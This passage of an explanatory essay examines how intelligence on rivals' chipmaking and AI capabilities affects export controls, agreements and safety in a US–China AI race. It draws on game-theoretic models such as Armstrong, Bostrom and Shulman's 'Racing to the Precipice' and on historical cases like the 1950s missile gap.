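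But this information is weaker than a foundry's sales records, and it can be misleading about where tools are, since SMIC reportedly obtained American tools from other Chinese companies. A visiting engineer might notice that a machine was missing from the factory that bought it, but since 2022 American rules have restricted what Americans can do to support advanced chip factories in China. Those rules make the factories harder to run, but they also remove some of the people best placed to see what happens inside.

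The United States will also learn less from China's dependence on foreign tools as Chinese suppliers improve. When SMIC replaces a foreign company's tools with Chinese ones, that company stops producing records of sales and service to SMIC. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to switch sooner, though China wanted to be self-sufficient before the controls began. The United States would probably have lost some of this information eventually, whatever its policy.

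The information in export reports is a poor reason on its own to sell China advanced chips, because an accurate count of a million H200s would do little to offset the computing power they gave Chinese developers. It is a stronger reason to rent chips to those developers through the cloud. A cloud company can see how many chips a developer is using and for how long, and the government can order the company to cut off access. If licences required the company to report that use, officials could learn more about Chinese training runs than they would by forcing the developer to move to a data centre in China.

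Before November 2026, BIS had no general rule requiring cloud companies to report such customers, so the United States allowed much of the renting without collecting the information. The new rule could correct this if BIS grants some licences and asks for regular reports in return. If BIS refuses nearly all licences, it will deny Chinese developers some computing power, but its best information about those developers may be out of date within a few months. Some of them will turn to Huawei's Ascend chips, including in Malaysia, where Huawei is looking for customers. If a data centre there used only Ascend chips, there would be no American exporter to report on it.

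## Does knowing more about a rival reduce the danger?

Governments pay for spies, satellites and inspectors because they expect that knowing more about a rival will make them safer, and it often does. But a government that learns a rival is close behind may skip safety precautions to stay ahead, in which case the information makes an accident more likely.

### False alarms, controls and agreements

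A government that overestimates a rival can start an unnecessary race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

In the late 1950s the United States mistakenly feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", hoping the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 better intelligence had shown that the Soviets had only 4, while the Americans had 40. The United States kept building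 even after the estimate was corrected, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Good estimates also help officials set export controls. If officials overestimate what China can make, they may drop a control that was working, and the forecast behind the H200 decision was probably too high.

Agreements depend on knowledge even more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers who would both benefit if both slowed down to let safety research keep up. Safety research advances at a speed *g*, a fraction of the developers' top speed. New capabilities stay hidden for a time *L*, so a developer that cheats can gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other notices. If safety research moves at half the top speed and a model stays hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint can last only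 if *L* is short enough. When the risk is low, the developers race even if *L* is short, and when it is very high, they can hold back however long *L* is.

The players in this model are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. If so, an agreement on algorithms would be harder to sustain than one on chips, because a new AI model is easier to hide than a chip factory.

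### The race in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how information could make a race more dangerous. Their model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins the race to build a very powerful AI.
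- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to both. If *e* is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

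Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard will therefore undercut the leader if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*

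The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the laggard a reason to do this, so it chooses *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. If the laggard's capability is only 0.7, the lead is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

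If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust its safety level to the size of its lead. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its own capability, so the leader chooses 0.75 in both races.

| Capabilities | Lead | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
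| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the close race much more dangerous and the uneven one slightly safer. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When each team knows both capabilities, even a strong team takes large risks if its rival is close, and two teams are close more often than both are weak.

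More information can also reduce the risk, even in this model. If *e* and *μ* are both halved, the chance of disaster falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when each also knows the other's.

Teams that don't know even their own capability are the safest, and in both of these examples they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers have since learned that adding computing power improves models fairly predictably, so governments can no longer count on that ignorance.

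### Assumptions that change the answer

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if *m* is 10. In their main example, with *e* at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. If luck matters more than that, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so even close rivals take more care.

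Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which methods will work. Whether AI is still at that stage is debatable. Predictable gains from computing power make the race more decisive. But rivals have often matched new AI models within months, so coming second may harm a country less than it would in a race with a single prize, which means a lower *e* in the model.

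In the basic model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect safety too, the risk rises regardless of what the two sides know. In an earlier model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a wider lead lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the Armstrong model's assumption about how bad a disaster would be. In the Armstrong model, a bitter rival has nothing to lose by gambling, because defeat is as bad as disaster. If disaster is much worse than defeat, both countries may choose to pause out of self-interest. The countries most tempted to race are near-equal rivals and those certain that superintelligence is possible, so learning more about the technology can be as dangerous as learning more about the rival.

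The evidence from real races is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases that fit their model, but so few hand-picked cases can't test it. In one, the Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they sped up and launched their own four months later. Another is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

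Laboratory evidence is more direct, though the stakes are much lower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Officials advised by a large bureaucracy may react differently to falling behind.

### One side or both

Only the frightened side has to learn the truth to correct a false alarm, and only the government that sets export controls needs good estimates to set them well. But a lasting agreement to hold back requires each side to see what the other is doing. The 80 per cent risk in the close race also depends on both sides knowing about each other. The leader cuts back on safety because it knows that the laggard could otherwise overtake it.

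Intelligence agencies usually try to inform one side in secret. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues model this, but the effect is easy to calculate for the bitter rivals above. Suppose the team with a capability of 1.5 secretly learns that its rival has 1.3. It can predict that the rival will choose a safety level of 0.65, so it can raise its own from 0.75 to almost 0.85 and still win. If the weaker team secretly learns its rival's capability instead, it can win by cutting its safety from 0.65 to just under 0.55. Averaged over all possible capabilities, these two effects cancel exactly, so the chance of disaster stays at 33 per cent, but the informed side wins 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. In this example, secret intelligence helps its owner without making the race more dangerous, as long as the other side doesn't find out. If the other side gets equally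 good information, the risk rises to 42 per cent.

Better information can even hurt the side that has it if the opponent knows about it and adapts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a defender does worse with a well-informed AI adviser than without one.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that a government that knows little about its rival may attack out of fear, while one that knows a great deal may attack because it is confident of winning.

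A company can also inform a rival by accident. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that warns the public about a danger it has found in its own AI. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a competitor may also take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if that happens, so they stay silent more often. Suppose 60 per cent of the laboratories that find a certain danger are advanced, and a competitor would speed up if it thought a laboratory that gave a warning was more than 50 per cent likely to be advanced. In the model, advanced laboratories may then warn only two-thirds as often as the others, which reduces their share of the warnings to 50 per cent.

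Companies react to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding finds that adding a confidential way to report dangers alongside public warnings would make each public warning less likely to prompt a competitor to speed up. If a laboratory's only reason for warning is to prevent an accident that would harm it too, its warnings lower the overall risk even though they sometimes speed up the race.

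Even when both sides are watching each other, faster information can make an agreement harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two developers who would each stop if the other did, but who fear that the other is the kind that never stops. In one of their examples, each gives the other only about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. The danger of racing is so great that even this little trust can be enough. What happens depends on how long each takes, on average, to notice that the other has stopped (the units of time are arbitrary):

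- If it takes more than about 2.3 units, they may both stop at once, because waiting to check would be too dangerous.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither ever does.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help.

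A government that knew a rival's capabilities exactly would still be unsure of the rival's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers two states, one of which may gain a decisive advantage from AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, and the other could not learn this from a complete list of its chips and models.

### The costs of finding out and telling others

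A government that acts on a secret may reveal how it learned that secret. If Washington published SMIC's exact yield, SMIC would look for whoever supplied the figure. The CIA's briefings to AI companies carry a similar risk.

Inspections don't require spies, but they can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who consider this trade-off between transparency and security a main reason arms control treaties fail. The paper suggests a partial remedy for AI. Data centres that train the most advanced models could be kept separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the first kind without seeing the second.

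A rival that realises how much outsiders are learning may also hide more. The Chinese military procurement documents that CSET studied are no longer online, and China has blacklisted TechInsights, though neither case proves that the research was the cause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the race itself is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy makes false alarms more likely, because analysts have less evidence to check their fears against.

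Officials can also favour estimates that support the policy they want. The Air Force, which made the alarming missile estimate of 1957, stood to receive many of the missiles that America built in response. That doesn't prove the Air Force exaggerated, since Khrushchev was trying hard to deceive it, but it had less reason than most to doubt his boasts. The same could happen with Huawei's chips, because published estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 805,000. An official who wanted to sell Nvidia chips to China could cite the high figure as proof that the controls had failed, and one who wanted to keep the controls could cite the low figure as proof that they were working.
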